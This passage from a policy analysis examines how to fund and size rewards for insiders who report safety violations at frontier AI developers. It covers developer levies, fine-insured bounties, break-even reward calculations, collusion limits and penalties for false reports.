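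An AI program could use the same two-stage design. The engineer might receive a fixed sum when the attorney general sued over the skipped test or a regulator ordered the company to run it, and later a share of any fine. The early payment would help with legal fees and lost wages when the engineer most needs the money. But $30,000 is less than three weeks' pay for the median engineer at Anthropic, according to figures Ganz and Koch cite. It would fall far short of the break-even reward, the smallest sum that covers what an insider expects to lose by reporting.

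The awards and the budget would both have to be much larger. The Treasury has committed $25 million to the Justice Department's program, though it has not specified how much of this is for awards. The full amount would cover 833 awards of $30,000 but only 12 of $2 million. AI companies have far fewer insiders than the health and benefits systems, so 12 awards might be enough for several years, but nobody knows how many reports there would be. California will have some evidence from January 2027, when SB 53 begins requiring the attorney general to send the legislature and the governor an annual summary of the reports received from AI developers' staff.

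The program's launch also showed the main danger of executive control over reward money. President Trump promised informants 1 percent of the fraud they reported, with no limit, and said of the awards, "I will be the arbitrator of all of these decisions," according to CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will compensate fraud whistleblowers* (2026). The published rules contain no such formula and leave every award to the Justice Department's discretion. An informant who heard the promise and read the rules would not know how much to expect or who would decide.

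The problem would be worse for AI, because the government is a customer of some frontier developers and in dispute with others. An administration could pay generously for reports about a company it disliked and ignore those about a company it favored. A law could reduce this risk by letting an independent board decide on rewards, fixing the amounts in advance and allowing appeals.

A fund also needs money every year, and legislators do not always fund the programs they create. SB 53 sets up a group to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute, but only "upon appropriation", meaning if the legislature later votes to fund it. If lawmakers wrote a reward fund the same way, an insider could file a qualifying report and find the fund empty. The law should provide several years of funding at the start and make any unpaid award a debt of the state.

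### A levy on developers

Lawmakers could fund rewards by charging the companies the program is meant to police instead of using general taxes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates. The US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which collects a tax on each barrel of oil, is a closer model because it can pay for a cleanup when nobody knows who spilled the oil or when the company responsible cannot pay.

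California could impose a levy on the large frontier developers defined in SB 53. If their combined annual revenue was $150 billion, a levy of 0.01 percent would raise $15 million a year, enough for five awards of $2 million and $5 million for staff to review reports. A developer with $50 billion in revenue would pay $5 million. The state would collect the money whether or not it won any cases, so the program could pay for reports that prevented a violation and for reports of dangers that were legal but that an agency acted on.

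The levy would charge careful companies the same rate as careless ones. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by putting fines into the fund and collecting the levy only to cover any shortfall, or by charging a higher rate to companies that had recently broken the law. The fund would also depend on a few frontier developers, each with a strong interest in keeping the rate low. If legislators had to renew the levy every few years, the companies could bargain over it each time.

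California's constitution poses a further obstacle because it treats many charges on businesses as taxes, which need a two-thirds vote in each house of the legislature. A fee that covers the reasonable cost of regulating a company can be exempt, but developers would probably argue that rewards for informants are not a regulatory cost.

### Fine-insured bounties

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has proposed fine-insured bounties as a general way to enforce the law. The government would set a large fine for a violation and promise part or all of it to whoever proves the violation. Everyone subject to the rule would have to carry insurance that covers the fine, which would give insurers a financial reason to make sure their customers obey the law.

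Suppose a law fined developers $200 million for releasing a model without a required test and gave $20 million of it to the first person to prove the violation in court. A developer would have to buy insurance against the fine before releasing a model. If the insurer thought there was a 2 percent chance each year of having to pay, it would charge at least $4 million. If the developer let the insurer's inspectors check its test records before each release, the chance might drop to 0.5 percent and the premium to about $1 million, saving the developer about $3 million a year. If its managers still skipped the test and an engineer proved it, the insurer would pay the fine, with $20 million going to the engineer and $180 million to the government.

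Unlike the SEC model, this approach makes money available even if the developer goes bankrupt, and it does not require the engineer to persuade an agency to act. Because a private person would be suing to enforce a public law, as in a qui tam suit, a federal version might face the same constitutional challenge.

Before the release, the insurer wants the developer to obey the rule. But once the managers have skipped the test, the insurer loses $200 million if the engineer succeeds, so it wants the violation to stay secret as much as the company does. The law would need to forbid insurers from retaliating against insiders or rewarding developers for keeping them quiet. It would also have to stop a developer from buying the policy from its own subsidiary, because then nobody outside the company would be checking the tests.

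Insurance adds little financial security for the richest developers. A company with $50 billion in revenue could pay $200 million itself, so the main benefit of the policy would be the outside inspector. For a smaller developer, the policy would also guarantee that the money would be available.

California's insurance code currently forbids insurers from covering penalties in unfair competition suits brought by the attorney general, the type of suit that OpenAI now faces, or losses caused by the insured's willful acts. Managers who cancel a test to meet a launch date are acting on purpose. Legislators would have to write an exception, and they may not want to let companies insure against deliberate violations.

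The largest difficulty is insuring fines scaled to catastrophic harm. Insurers could probably cover a fixed fine of $200 million for skipping a test, especially if several shared the risk. But if lawmakers wanted the fine to match the harm that a dangerous model could do, they might have to set it at hundreds of billions of dollars. Insurers stay solvent by covering many customers whose losses are unlikely to happen together, and by basing prices on past losses. There are only a few frontier developers, their models may share the same flaws, and no AI system has caused a catastrophe that insurers could use to set prices.

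Nuclear power faced a similar problem. Private insurers cover about $500 million per US reactor site, reactor operators share the cost of a second layer of more than $15 billion, and federal law limits the industry's liability beyond that. An AI scheme could copy this arrangement, but the public would still bear the largest losses. That would weaken developers' incentive to prevent those losses, which the insurance is meant to strengthen.

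Fine-insured bounties therefore work better for fixed duties, such as running a test or reporting an incident, than for the harm itself. They do not help if no law imposes the duty.

### Private money

Donors could start paying insiders without waiting for any legislature. After OpenAI's exit agreements became public, one suggestion was that donors cover half of what a whistleblower loses. Under that scheme, Kokotajlo would have received $850,000 to $1 million if he had lost his equity. Because this compensates for a loss rather than rewarding a useful report, donors could pay even if the government did nothing with the information or the company had broken no law. An insider in either version of the skipped test could qualify.

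Donors would need rules about what counts as a loss. Kokotajlo kept his equity in the end, so a donor who had paid him immediately would have wanted the money back. Donors would also have to decide whether to pay people like Jacob Coxon, who gave up equity but had no violation to report. If donors compensated everyone who resigned to warn the public about AI, 20 people with $2 million each in unvested equity would cost them $40 million. If they paid only for reports of specific misconduct, somebody would have to investigate the claims without a government's power to demand documents.

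The same proposal included an annual prize of about $100,000 for someone who had made a personal sacrifice to act with integrity in AI. A panel of judges could award it after the facts were clear, which would avoid many of these disputes. But an insider deciding whether to report could not count on winning it later.

Paying for confidential information is also legally risky. Federal trade secret law prohibits obtaining a secret by bribing someone or persuading them to break a duty of secrecy. If a donor paid the engineer for the messages canceling the test, the developer could sue the donor under that law and for encouraging the engineer to break a confidentiality agreement. The donor might also face a criminal investigation. The federal trade secret immunity for whistleblowers would not protect the donor.

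A donor's legal risk is probably lower if they never see the information, pay only people who took it to the government, and decide on the payment after the report. Publicly promising to cover whistleblowers' future losses weakens that defense, because a court might see the promise as an inducement. But without the promise, the money does little to change anyone's decision about whether to report.

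Private payments could also damage the case the insider is trying to help. Federal law makes it a crime to pay a witness for testimony under oath, apart from expenses such as travel and lost time. Even a lawful payment would help the developer's lawyers attack the insider's credibility in court, especially if the donor was a rival company or a group that campaigns against AI development.

Lawmakers could remove much of this risk by licensing private funds. A licensed fund would pay only for reports to the government, never handle the documents, disclose its donors to the regulator and refuse money from competing developers. In return, the law would protect the fund and its donors from trade secret and contract claims. Insiders could then rely on a fund's advance promise to cover part of their losses.

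## Setting the size of a reward

A useful reward is at least as large as the insider's potential losses from reporting and no larger than the amount the wrongdoer stands to pay. Within that range, lawmakers have to decide whether a report about a more dangerous model should earn more, and how to measure the danger.

### The break-even reward

An insider who reports can lose money whether or not the government ever pays a reward. The reward therefore has to be larger than the loss, to make up for the times when no payment comes. The smallest sum that does this is the break-even reward:

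break-even reward = expected loss ÷ chance of payment

Suppose the engineer in the skipped-test example would lose $2 million by reporting, about what Kokotajlo put at risk at OpenAI, and has a 25 percent chance of receiving a reward. The reward would have to be $8 million for the engineer to break even on average, because 25 percent of $8 million is $2 million. To pay that much, the government would have to collect a sanction of about $26.7 million if the reward is 30 percent of the sanction, the most the SEC can pay, or $80 million if it is 10 percent.

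The 25 percent chance of a reward is a guess, because no agency has run such a program for AI. To pay the engineer a share of a fine, the agency has to pursue the report, win the case and collect the money. If each step has a 63 percent chance of success, all three succeed about a quarter of the time. An engineer who can hand over the messages canceling the test has a much better chance than the average person who sends a tip to the SEC. The SEC paid 47 people in a year when it received nearly 25,000 tips, most of them unhelpful. At those odds, the break-even reward would be more than $1 billion.

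The reward also needs to be larger if it comes late. Kim Gwang-ho received his award about five years after he gave regulators his evidence on Hyundai's engines. If the engineer could otherwise earn 10 percent a year on the money, a five-year wait would raise the break-even reward from $8 million to about $12.9 million.

The formula also values a gamble at its average outcome, which few people with a family would do. Suppose the engineer has $2.35 million and has about 85 percent of it at stake, as Kokotajlo did. Economists often assume that each doubling of a person's wealth is worth the same to them. On that assumption, the engineer would accept a 75 percent chance of ending up with $350,000 only if the other 25 percent brought more than $700 million, which no program could pay.

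Conscience, by contrast, lowers the reward needed. An engineer who would give up $1 million to stop a dangerous release needs a reward of $4 million instead of $8 million. Lawmakers cannot observe how much each person would sacrifice, so the formula gives a rough target for the scheme as a whole and will be wrong for many individuals.

### How protection lowers the figure

Anti-retaliation protection reduces the expected loss. If the chance of payment is 25 percent, each dollar cut from that loss lowers the break-even reward by $4. The next table starts from the engineer's $2 million and varies how likely the developer is to retaliate and how much of the loss the engineer can expect to recover through legal remedies.

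| Situation | Expected loss | Break-even reward | Sanction needed at a 30 percent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain retaliation, nothing restored | $2 million | $8 million | $26.7 million |
| 50 percent chance of retaliation, nothing restored | $1 million | $4 million | $13.3 million |
| 50 percent chance, a quarter of the loss restored | $750,000 | $3 million | $10 million |
| 50 percent chance, half restored | $500,000 | $2 million | $6.7 million |
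| 50 percent chance, nine-tenths restored | $100,000 | $400,000 | $1.3 million |

For the cautious engineer with $2.35 million, protection matters even more. With a 50 percent chance of retaliation and half the loss restored, the reward needed falls from more than $700 million to about $3.6 million. The developer that retaliates, not the reward fund, pays for the remedies.

How much a remedy restores at a frontier developer depends largely on how it treats equity. Gitau and colleagues warn that employees can have several times their salary locked up in shares. Courts have sometimes awarded unvested equity as damages, but they have also called such losses speculative, and in *Shah v. Skillz* a court held that stock options are not wages.

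An engineer on Anthropic's median pay of about $557,000, half of it in equity, would lose about $1.1 million in pay if they were out of work for two years before winning a retaliation case. Under a law that provides double back pay, the court might double only the salary half, which would also make the award about $1.1 million. The doubling, which Congress meant as an extra, would then only replace the lost equity. It would not cover any rise in the share price, or vested shares that the company took back.

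Gitau and colleagues therefore want the law to say that double back pay includes equity and similar compensation, which would bring the award in this example to about $2.2 million. They argue that a remedy covering only 20 to 30 percent of the real loss is inadequate, and that $600,000 is a small sum for a company spending $6 billion a year on stock compensation. Courts should find Anthropic's equity easier to value now that the company is listed and its shares have a market price. OpenAI has given some staff profit participation units, which entitle them to a share of profits and are harder to value.

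Gitau and colleagues also mention accelerated vesting, which would immediately give a wronged employee the shares due to vest in later years. They compare this incentive to the SEC's rewards. An engineer with three years of shares left, worth $280,000 a year, would receive $840,000 in shares without working those years. However, only employees who prove they suffered retaliation would benefit.

Lawmakers could turn accelerated vesting into a reward by requiring the developer to release an insider's unvested shares whenever an agency acts on their report. The reward would roughly match what the insider had at stake, and the government would not need a fund to pay it. But the developer would have to learn who had reported, so the insider could not get the shares and stay anonymous.

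### What whistleblowers have lost so far

The best evidence on whistleblowers' actual losses comes from *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021), a study of more than 5,000 suits that whistleblowers filed under the False Claims Act between 1994 and 2012. As much as ten years later, whistleblowers earned up to 8.6 percent, or $6,500, less a year than people of the same gender and similar age who had held similar jobs at the same company. The expected reward was about $140,000, enough to cover that loss for more than 21 years.

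The income figure is rough because the study used the median income of each person's neighborhood. Employees' lawsuits described no retaliation in only 21 percent of cases, which makes the 50 percent in the table above look optimistic. Some of the retaliation was harassment or threats, which may cost the victim no money.

Ordinary employees can therefore gain more than they lose under the existing shares. At Anthropic's median pay, the same 8.6 percent would be about $48,000 a year, so $140,000 would cover less than three years, before counting any forfeited equity.

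Larger payments seem to bring in more reports. Dey and colleagues studied three appeals court rulings that made whistleblower suits more lucrative in some parts of the country. Courts there received 6.9 percent more suits afterward.

In January 2026 the Justice Department paid the first award under its antitrust reward program, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Department of Justice Antitrust Division Announces Whistleblower Rewards Program*. The award was $1 million, in a case that brought a $3.28 million fine against EBLOCK, an online platform for used cars. If a whistleblower has a 25 percent chance of being paid, a $1 million award covers an expected loss of up to $250,000. That would be plenty for many people in the used-car trade but too little for an engineer with $2 million in equity and weak legal protection.

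### Givati's model of the best reward

The break-even reward is the amount one insider needs. A government also wants to know how much it must offer to deter companies from breaking the law. Yehonatan Givati, a law professor at the Hebrew University, studied this with a mathematical model (Givati 2016, *A theory of whistleblower rewards*).

The model has an employer, who decides whether to break the law, and an employee, who may report it. Reporting harms the employee, for example through ostracism, stress or worse job prospects. The employee can also make a false report, which may succeed. The employer breaks the law if the gain is larger than the expected sanction. A reward makes a report more likely and so raises the expected sanction.

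This simplified example uses invented numbers and ignores false reports. Suppose skipping the test gains the developer $10 million, the sanction is $100 million, and a report succeeds 25 percent of the time. To deter the developer, the chance of a report must be at least 40 percent, because 40 percent of 25 percent of $100 million is $10 million. The government knows only that an engineer's personal cost of reporting is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to $4 million. To persuade the 40 percent of engineers with the lowest costs, the expected reward must be $1.6 million. The engineer collects only if the report succeeds, so the reward itself must be $1.6 million divided by 25 percent, or $6.4 million.

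| Change to the example | Chance of a report needed | Reward needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 percent | $6.4 million |
| Developer's gain doubles to $20 million | 80 percent | $12.8 million |
| Sanction halves to $50 million | 80 percent | $12.8 million |
| Personal costs range up to $8 million | 40 percent | $12.8 million |
| A report succeeds only 20 percent of the time | 50 percent | $10 million |

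The third row implies a problem for rewards funded from sanctions. Givati (2017), in *Of Snitches and Riches*, points out that less severe violations may need larger rewards, because the law usually punishes them less and only a higher chance of detection can make up for that. But a reward set as a percentage of the sanction halves when the sanction halves, even though deterrence then requires it to double.

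The SEC's rules reduce this effect. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Criteria for determining amount of award*, a whistleblower generally receives the full 30 percent if that comes to $5 million or less, provided they were not culpable, did not delay unreasonably and gave more than limited help. The SEC may also raise an award because the dollar amount is small, but may not cut one because it is large. An AI program with low fines could copy both rules, though a reward of 30 percent of a small fine would still be small.

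No reward can deter a developer whose gain from a violation exceeds the sanction, because it would profit even if it were certain to be reported. In the skipped test, managers cancel a three-week test ten days before launch, so running it would delay the release by at least 11 days. If the new model would bring in an extra $1 billion a year, those 11 days are worth about $30 million. The maximum fine under SB 53 for the broken promise is $1 million, so the threat of a report would not change the managers' decision. A reward could still get the information to the government in time for it to act.

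Givati also concludes that different people may need different rewards for the same information. His example is young employees at a start-up, who have more future earnings to lose than workers about to retire from a carmaker. He wrote in 2017 that none of the factors in the SEC's rules matched the ones in his model. That was a slight overstatement, since the rules list "unique hardships" among the reasons to raise an award.

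Scaling rewards to each whistleblower's losses would mean paying an AI engineer with $5 million in unvested shares far more than an outside evaluator who reported the same canceled test. Taxpayers and juries might find that hard to accept. It would be cleaner to base retaliation remedies on each person's losses and pay everyone the same reward for the same report.

One result in Givati's 2016 model is an argument against rewards in a high-pay industry. The best reward rises with the whistleblower's personal losses up to a point, but when those losses are very large, it falls to zero. Givati explains that society then does better to tolerate the violation than to bear the losses from whistleblowing. This argument is weaker than it looks for AI, because much of an insider's loss is forfeited equity, which goes back to the company and its other shareholders. The reward has to cover that loss,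 but the equity is only transferred, so society is no poorer. The stress and the wasted career are real losses to society, but the harm from a dangerous model could be much larger.

### The collusion limit

Beri and Baker's upper limit, that a reward must be smaller than the sanction, stops a company and an employee from staging a violation and splitting the profit. The limit should be somewhat tighter, because the company also keeps whatever it gained from the violation. Suppose releasing a model early is worth $4 million, the fine is $10 million and the reward is $7 million. The reward is below the fine, but the company and the employee together still gain $1 million. The reward therefore has to be smaller than the sanction minus the gain. A 30 percent share meets this condition as long as the gain is less than 70 percent of the sanction.

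Rewards that come from a public fund or a levy can easily exceed the limit. A flat $2 million reward for reporting a violation with a $1 million fine would leave $1 million for the developer and the whistleblower to share. A developer with billions in revenue would be unlikely to risk its reputation for that sum, but a struggling start-up just large enough to fall under the law might.

The limit also assumes that the company acts as one person, but the shareholders, rather than the manager who cancels a test, pay the fine. If a manager and an engineer agreed to skip the test and report it, they could share a $3 million reward from a $10 million fine at their employer's expense. The limit does not prevent this, so lawmakers have to refuse payment to anyone who planned the violation and make it a crime to share a reward with such a person.

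The company may also pay the employee to stay silent, a case that Givati covers in an extension of the model. The engineer in the earlier example would lose $2 million by reporting and have a 25 percent chance of an $8 million reward. Reporting leaves this person no better or worse off on average, so almost any payment for silence would be more attractive. A report would cost the company an expected 25 percent of $26.7 million, about $6.7 million, so it can afford a large payment. As long as rewards stay below sanctions, the company can pay one person more for silence than that person could expect to gain by reporting.

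Buying the silence of a whole team is much harder. If 12 people knew about the canceled test, the $6.7 million would come to about $556,000 each, and the company would waste all of it if one person refused. A reward program should still ban payments for silence, as SEC Rule 21F-17 does for securities violations. OpenAI's old exit agreements, which linked staff's equity to their silence, show that the problem is real.

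An AI program could cap the rewards for very large sanctions. Under the 2024 terms of the Justice Department's corporate pilot, a whistleblower could receive up to 30 percent of the first $100 million forfeited, 5 percent of the next $400 million and nothing beyond that, for a maximum of $50 million, according to Carlton Fields' *DOJ Launches Corporate Whistleblower Awards Pilot Program*. A similar cap would deter few AI whistleblowers, because few insiders would need more than $50 million to break even, and it would give people less reason to stage a violation. It may also reassure employers. De Mot (2024), in *Whistle-blowing and the incentive to hire*, models an employer who may turn away a productive worker for fear of a report. At a frontier developer, that worker could be a safety evaluator, since evaluators are the most likely to find something reportable.

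### Valuing averted harm

The obvious measure of how much good a report did is the harm it averted, which is the reduction in the chance of a disaster multiplied by the damage the disaster would have done. The insider's loss does not measure that benefit.

Suppose an engineer reports an untested model that might contribute to an accident costing $1 billion. If the report lowered the chance of that accident by 0.1 percentage points, it averted $1 million in expected harm, and a 10 percent share would give the engineer $100,000. If it lowered the chance by 10 points, it averted $100 million, and the engineer would receive $10 million. Nobody can currently tell which estimate is right. The damage is also uncertain. If the accident might cost anything from $1 billion to $1 trillion, the estimates of averted harm run from $1 million to $100 billion.

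The value of a report also depends on when someone calculates it. Suppose one untested model in 50 would help with a weapon, and releasing such a model adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a $1 billion attack. The report is worth $1 million on the day the engineer makes it. If a regulator then orders the test, the report turns out to be worth $50 million if the model is dangerous and nothing if it is harmless, even though the engineer took the same risk and supplied the same messages in both cases.

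The value of the engineer's report also depends on what would have happened without it. The developer might have run the test after the launch, another employee might have reported, or a critic outside the company might have found the flaw. Each possibility lowers the report's value. In a dispute over the amount, each side would hire experts to argue about these hypotheticals.

Some agencies do count prevented losses. Whistleblower Network News reports that Britain's tax authority considers "the value of loss prevented" when it pays informants. Its officials can estimate that loss from a known tax rate and the sums in a company's accounts. The SEC's rules also include potential harm, but only as one of several factors that move an award between 10 and 30 percent of the sanction. Misjudging the harm can therefore throw the award off by a factor of three at most, whereas the estimates in the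 accident example differ by a factor of 100.

### Four ways to avoid the estimate

Lawmakers could set fixed amounts by severity. A program might pay $2 million for reporting that a developer skipped a required test, $4 million for reporting that it hid a dangerous result, and $8 million for reporting that it released a model that had failed the company's own danger threshold. An engineer could look up the amount before deciding whether to report, and officials would only have to establish facts that company records can prove. The lowest amount matches the break-even reward for an engineer who faces a 50 percent chance of retaliation and would recover half of the resulting loss. But each category would group minor cases with serious ones, and the developer and the insider would fight over cases near a boundary.

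A panel could instead judge each report afterward, once the test results and the company's response are known. It could then distinguish a missed formality from a near disaster, but it would also tend to reward luck, paying more when the model turned out to be dangerous. A panel that might pay $500,000 or $3.5 million is also less attractive to the engineer than a certain $2 million, even though the average is the same.

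Alternatively, the law could set a damage figure for each type of violation and pay the insider a share of it. If releasing a model without a required test counted as $100 million of damage, a 2 percent share would give the engineer $2 million. The False Claims Act works partly this way, because its penalty for each false claim does not depend on proving harm. Lawmakers could base both the developer's fine and the insider's reward on the same figure, which would make it easy to keep the reward below the fine. The figure would be arbitrary, and developers would lobby to lower it.

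The table applies these methods to the skipped test, using the figures above.

| Method | Reward if the model proves harmless | Reward if it proves dangerous | Can the engineer know the amount in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent of averted harm, judged after the test | Nothing | $5 million | No |
| Fixed amount for a skipped test | $2 million | $2 million | Yes |
| Panel | Perhaps $500,000 | Perhaps $3.5 million | Only the range |
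| 2 percent of a statutory damage figure | $2 million | $2 million | Yes |

Any of these can be combined with payment in stages. The Justice Department argues that its early payments for fraud tips make people more certain of how much they will receive and when. Early payments also lower the total that a program must promise. Suppose the protected engineer, with an expected loss of $500,000, has a 60 percent chance that the regulator will order the test but only a 25 percent chance that it will eventually collect a fine. A single payment at the end would have to be $2 million to cover the expected loss. Two payments totaling $1.3 million would be worth the same on average, with $500,000 paid when the regulator issues the order and $800,000 after it collects the fine. The program's expected cost is $500,000 either way, but the engineer is much less likely to end up with nothing if the payment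 is split.

Fixed amounts paid in stages look like the best starting point for a new AI whistleblower program. Lawmakers could let a panel add a bonus for exceptional reports, up to a published maximum. If the panel could only add to the fixed sum, a harmless test result would not reduce the engineer's reward.

### The reward for waiting

Sanctions usually grow as a violation continues, and so do rewards funded by them. Depoorter and De Mot (2004), in *Whistle Blowing*, argue that whenever rewards depend on the money recovered, whistleblowers have a reason to let a fraud run longer than is good for society. The risk that a colleague will report first gives them a reason to report sooner, but it cannot fully solve the problem, because stigma and lost job prospects also discourage colleagues from reporting.

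Suppose a developer releases a model every six months, skips the promised test each time, and owes California the maximum fine of $1 million for each broken promise. An engineer with a 30 percent share would earn $300,000 by reporting after the first release and $600,000 by reporting after the second. If there is a 20 percent chance that someone else reports first, waiting would earn the engineer $480,000 on average. The engineer gains by waiting if that chance is below half, and it may be far lower if only a few people know about the skipped tests.

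Real whistleblowers do not seem to wait long. In Beri and Baker's sample, at least 67 percent made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. But hardly any of them could have earned a reward, so they generally had no financial reason to wait. In the same sample, ongoing wrongdoing with a known end date lasted a median of about three years, time enough for six releases in this example.

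The SEC's rules let it raise an award for a timely report and lower one for unreasonable delay, especially if the person came forward only after hearing of an investigation. In one case the agency reduced an award and stated that the amount "could have been higher had this whistleblower not hesitated", according to Barnes & Thornburg's *SEC Reduces Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Award for Unreasonable Delay*. But the SEC cannot go below the legal minimum of 10 percent, so a whistleblower still earns more by waiting once the sanction has more than tripled. In the example, 10 percent of the $4 million owed after the fourth release is $400,000, more than the $300,000 for reporting after the first.

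A program can remove the incentive to delay reporting by paying less as time passes. The next table compares a 30 percent share of the fines with a hypothetical schedule that starts high.

| When the engineer reports | 30 percent of the fines | Declining schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first launch, so that the test takes place | Nothing | $2 million |
| Within 30 days of the first launch | $300,000 | $1.5 million |
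| After the second launch | $600,000 | $1 million |
| After the fourth launch | $1.2 million | $750,000 |

The two columns give the engineer opposite incentives. The declining schedule pays most for a report that prevents the violation, and since a prevented violation produces no fine, the money has to come from another source. The $2 million and $1.5 million payments also break the collusion limit, because they exceed the fines owed by those dates, which are zero and $1 million. Lawmakers would need higher fines and strict rules against paying anyone who planned the violation.

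A program that keeps the percentage model could instead limit which fines count toward the reward. The engineer's share would come only from fines for violations committed up to 30 days after the engineer first saw the evidence. Waiting longer while the developer skipped three more tests would not increase the reward, and the government would keep the rest of the fines.

Either method can cut the reward too much. Someone who hesitated for a year and finds that the reward has shrunk to nothing has little reason to come forward, even though late information may still prevent the next release. The schedule above therefore never falls to zero. The program should also excuse time spent getting legal advice or raising the problem inside the company. Under its rules, the SEC allows for legitimate reasons to delay and considers how promptly a person reported internally as well as to the agency.

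## Screening out false and mistaken reports

A reward large enough to persuade a cautious engineer to come forward will also attract false and mistaken reports. The agency has to screen these out without punishing people who made honest mistakes.

### Lies, errors and disagreements

Suppose the developer in the skipped-test example did run the test after all. An employee with a grudge could knowingly make a false report by forging a message canceling the test and claiming the reward. An engineer could make a mistaken report after reading genuine messages canceling the test, not knowing that managers later hired an outside laboratory to run it. Two people can also agree on every fact and still disagree about the risk. If a model's safeguards block 97 percent of dangerous requests, one evaluator may think the release reckless and another may think it reasonable.

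Rewards probably increase mistaken reports more than deliberate lies. The law professor Amanda Rose, whom Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo quote in *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* (2017), thinks the SEC prevents most fabrications by taking tips under penalty of perjury and paying only for successful cases. She worries more that a large reward could lead people to see honest conduct as suspicious. For example, an engineer who hopes for $2 million may sincerely read an ambiguous message as proof that a safety test was canceled.

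Whether rewards encourage people to report disagreements about safety depends on what the law covers. If it pays only for violations, an evaluator who merely thinks the safeguards are too weak cannot claim a reward. If it also pays for reports of a substantial and specific danger, the same opinion could earn millions, and penalties for lying would not deter an evaluator who sincerely holds it.

### How wrongly accepted reports weaken the law

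Suppose the fine for skipping a required test is $10 million, and a developer that skips it has a 40 percent chance of being fined. If developers that run the test are never fined, running it saves $4 million in fines on average. But if officials sometimes believe inaccurate reports, so that a developer that ran the test still has a 10 percent chance of being fined, it pays $1 million on average despite obeying the law. Running the test then saves only $3 million.

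incentive to comply = fine × (chance of paying when guilty − chance of paying when innocent)

A developer that would gain $3.5 million by skipping the test would run it in the first case and skip it in the second. Lawmakers could restore the $4 million incentive by raising the fine to about $13.3 million, but innocent developers would then lose $1.33 million each on average.

Givati argues that in many cases, the more likely a false report is to succeed, the higher the reward should be, because a larger reward brings in proportionally more true reports than false ones. If a larger reward raised the guilty developer's chance of paying from 40 to 60 percent and the innocent developer's from 10 to 15 percent, the incentive to comply would rise from $3 million to $4.5 million. But if the two chances rose to 45 and 25 percent instead, the incentive would fall to $2 million.

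In Givati's formal model in *A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards*, the best reward rises with the risk of false reports at some levels of risk and falls at others. Givati also finds that paying whistleblowers works better than hiring police and investigators when the risk of a false report is small. Inspectors are a more realistic alternative to whistleblowers for AI than for securities. The SEC cannot check every company's accounts, but an AI regulator with legal access could ask the few frontier developers for their test results before each major release.

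### Penalties for lying

Buccirossi and his co-authors, all economists, model the choice facing an employee who knows whether the company broke the law. An employee who reports collects a reward if the case succeeds and pays a penalty for lying if it fails. In the model, courts sometimes acquit guilty companies and convict innocent ones.

Suppose employees receive $2 million if a court convicts the company they report and face a penalty if it doesn't. The court convicts 80 percent of the guilty companies reported and 10 percent of the innocent ones. A liar has a 10 percent chance of the reward, worth $200,000 on average, and a 90 percent chance of the penalty, so lying pays unless the penalty is more than about $222,000. An honest employee has an 80 percent chance of the reward and a 20 percent chance of the penalty, and would stay silent only if the penalty were more than $8 million. Any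 penalty between those figures discourages lies without discouraging true reports.

The range of penalties that work is narrower when courts are less accurate. If the court convicted 60 percent of guilty companies and 40 percent of innocent ones, the penalty would have to be between $1.33 million and $3 million. In this version of the model, a penalty equal to the reward works whenever courts are right more often than wrong. But few employees could pay $2 million, so Buccirossi and colleagues conclude that programs with large rewards need criminal penalties for people who fabricate information.

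Retaliation hurts honest employees and liars alike. If anyone who reports loses $500,000 to retaliation, the liar in the first example would expect to lose $300,000 by reporting, even without a penalty for lying. If the law then prevented all retaliation, the liar would expect to gain $200,000, so better protection makes penalties for lying more important. When some retaliation remains, one workable reward is the penalty plus twice the loss from retaliation. With a $1 million penalty and a $500,000 loss, the reward would be $2 million. The honest employee would then expect to gain $900,000 and the liar to lose $1.2 million.

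An acquittal does not show that the employee who reported the company lied, so a more realistic version of the model adds a separate trial of the employee. Suppose that when the case against the company fails, the second court convicts 60 percent of liars and 5 percent of honest employees. A liar's overall chance of conviction is then 54 percent, and an honest employee's is 1 percent. If an employee would pay $10 million to avoid the prison sentence, the expected cost of that sentence is $5.4 million for a liar and $100,000 for an honest employee.

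Courts could also demand stronger evidence from witnesses who stand to be paid. This would protect innocent companies, but it would let more guilty ones escape and make honest reports less worthwhile. The Justice Department's antitrust division once opposed a reward program partly because it expected courts to react this way, but it has since set one up. In the model, only greater accuracy always helps, because it raises the honest employee's chance of success and lowers the liar's.

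The model assumes that the employee always knows whether the company is guilty, so it leaves out mistaken reports, the most likely problem at an AI developer. A law that punished everyone whose report failed would punish the engineer who had not heard about the outside laboratory. Penalties should therefore apply only to people who knew their report was false.

### What existing programs have received

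There is little evidence that rewards have produced many lies. A policy brief from the FREE Network, a group of economics institutes, reports only a few anecdotal cases of malicious or false reporting. The National Whistleblower Center, which campaigns for rewards, argues that false reports are rare because prosecutors must vet a tip and win a case with it before anyone is paid. Neither point proves that lies are rare, because agencies keep tips confidential and a lie that officials reject at once would seldom become public.

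Large numbers of unhelpful reports are a better-documented problem, as the SEC's figures show.

| Fiscal year | Whistleblower tips | Sent by two people | Sent by everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About 18,000 | About 7,000 | About 11,000 |
| 2024 | About 24,980 | More than 14,000 | About 11,000 |
| 2025 | About 27,000 | About 12,000 | About 15,000 |

The same two people account for the middle column in all three years. Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out* attributes almost all the growth between 2023 and 2024 to them. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) implies that tips from everyone else rose by more than a third the following year. Staff also have to sort other complaints and referrals, and the SEC received 53,753 reports of all kinds in 2025, according to Phillips & Cohen's *SEC Announces 2025 Enforcement Results*.

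The SEC rewarded 47 people in 2024 and 48 in 2025, fewer than one for every 500 tips received. The other tips were not necessarily false, because an award often comes years after the tip, and an accurate tip earns nothing if the case is too small or the staff never used the information. The agency refused awards to 275 people in 2025, and the reasons it usually gives for refusing concern how the tip was used or submitted rather than whether it was true.

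Suits under the False Claims Act are also increasing. Whistleblowers filed 980 in fiscal 2024 and a record 1,297 in fiscal 2025, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. By spring 2026 they had filed more than 780, on pace for another record. The Justice Department's *FOCUS Initiative for Data Miners Filing Qui Tam Complaints* (2026) attributes much of the increase to data miners, people and companies that search public records for signs of fraud. Data miners have filed more than 45 percent of the suits since fiscal 2024.

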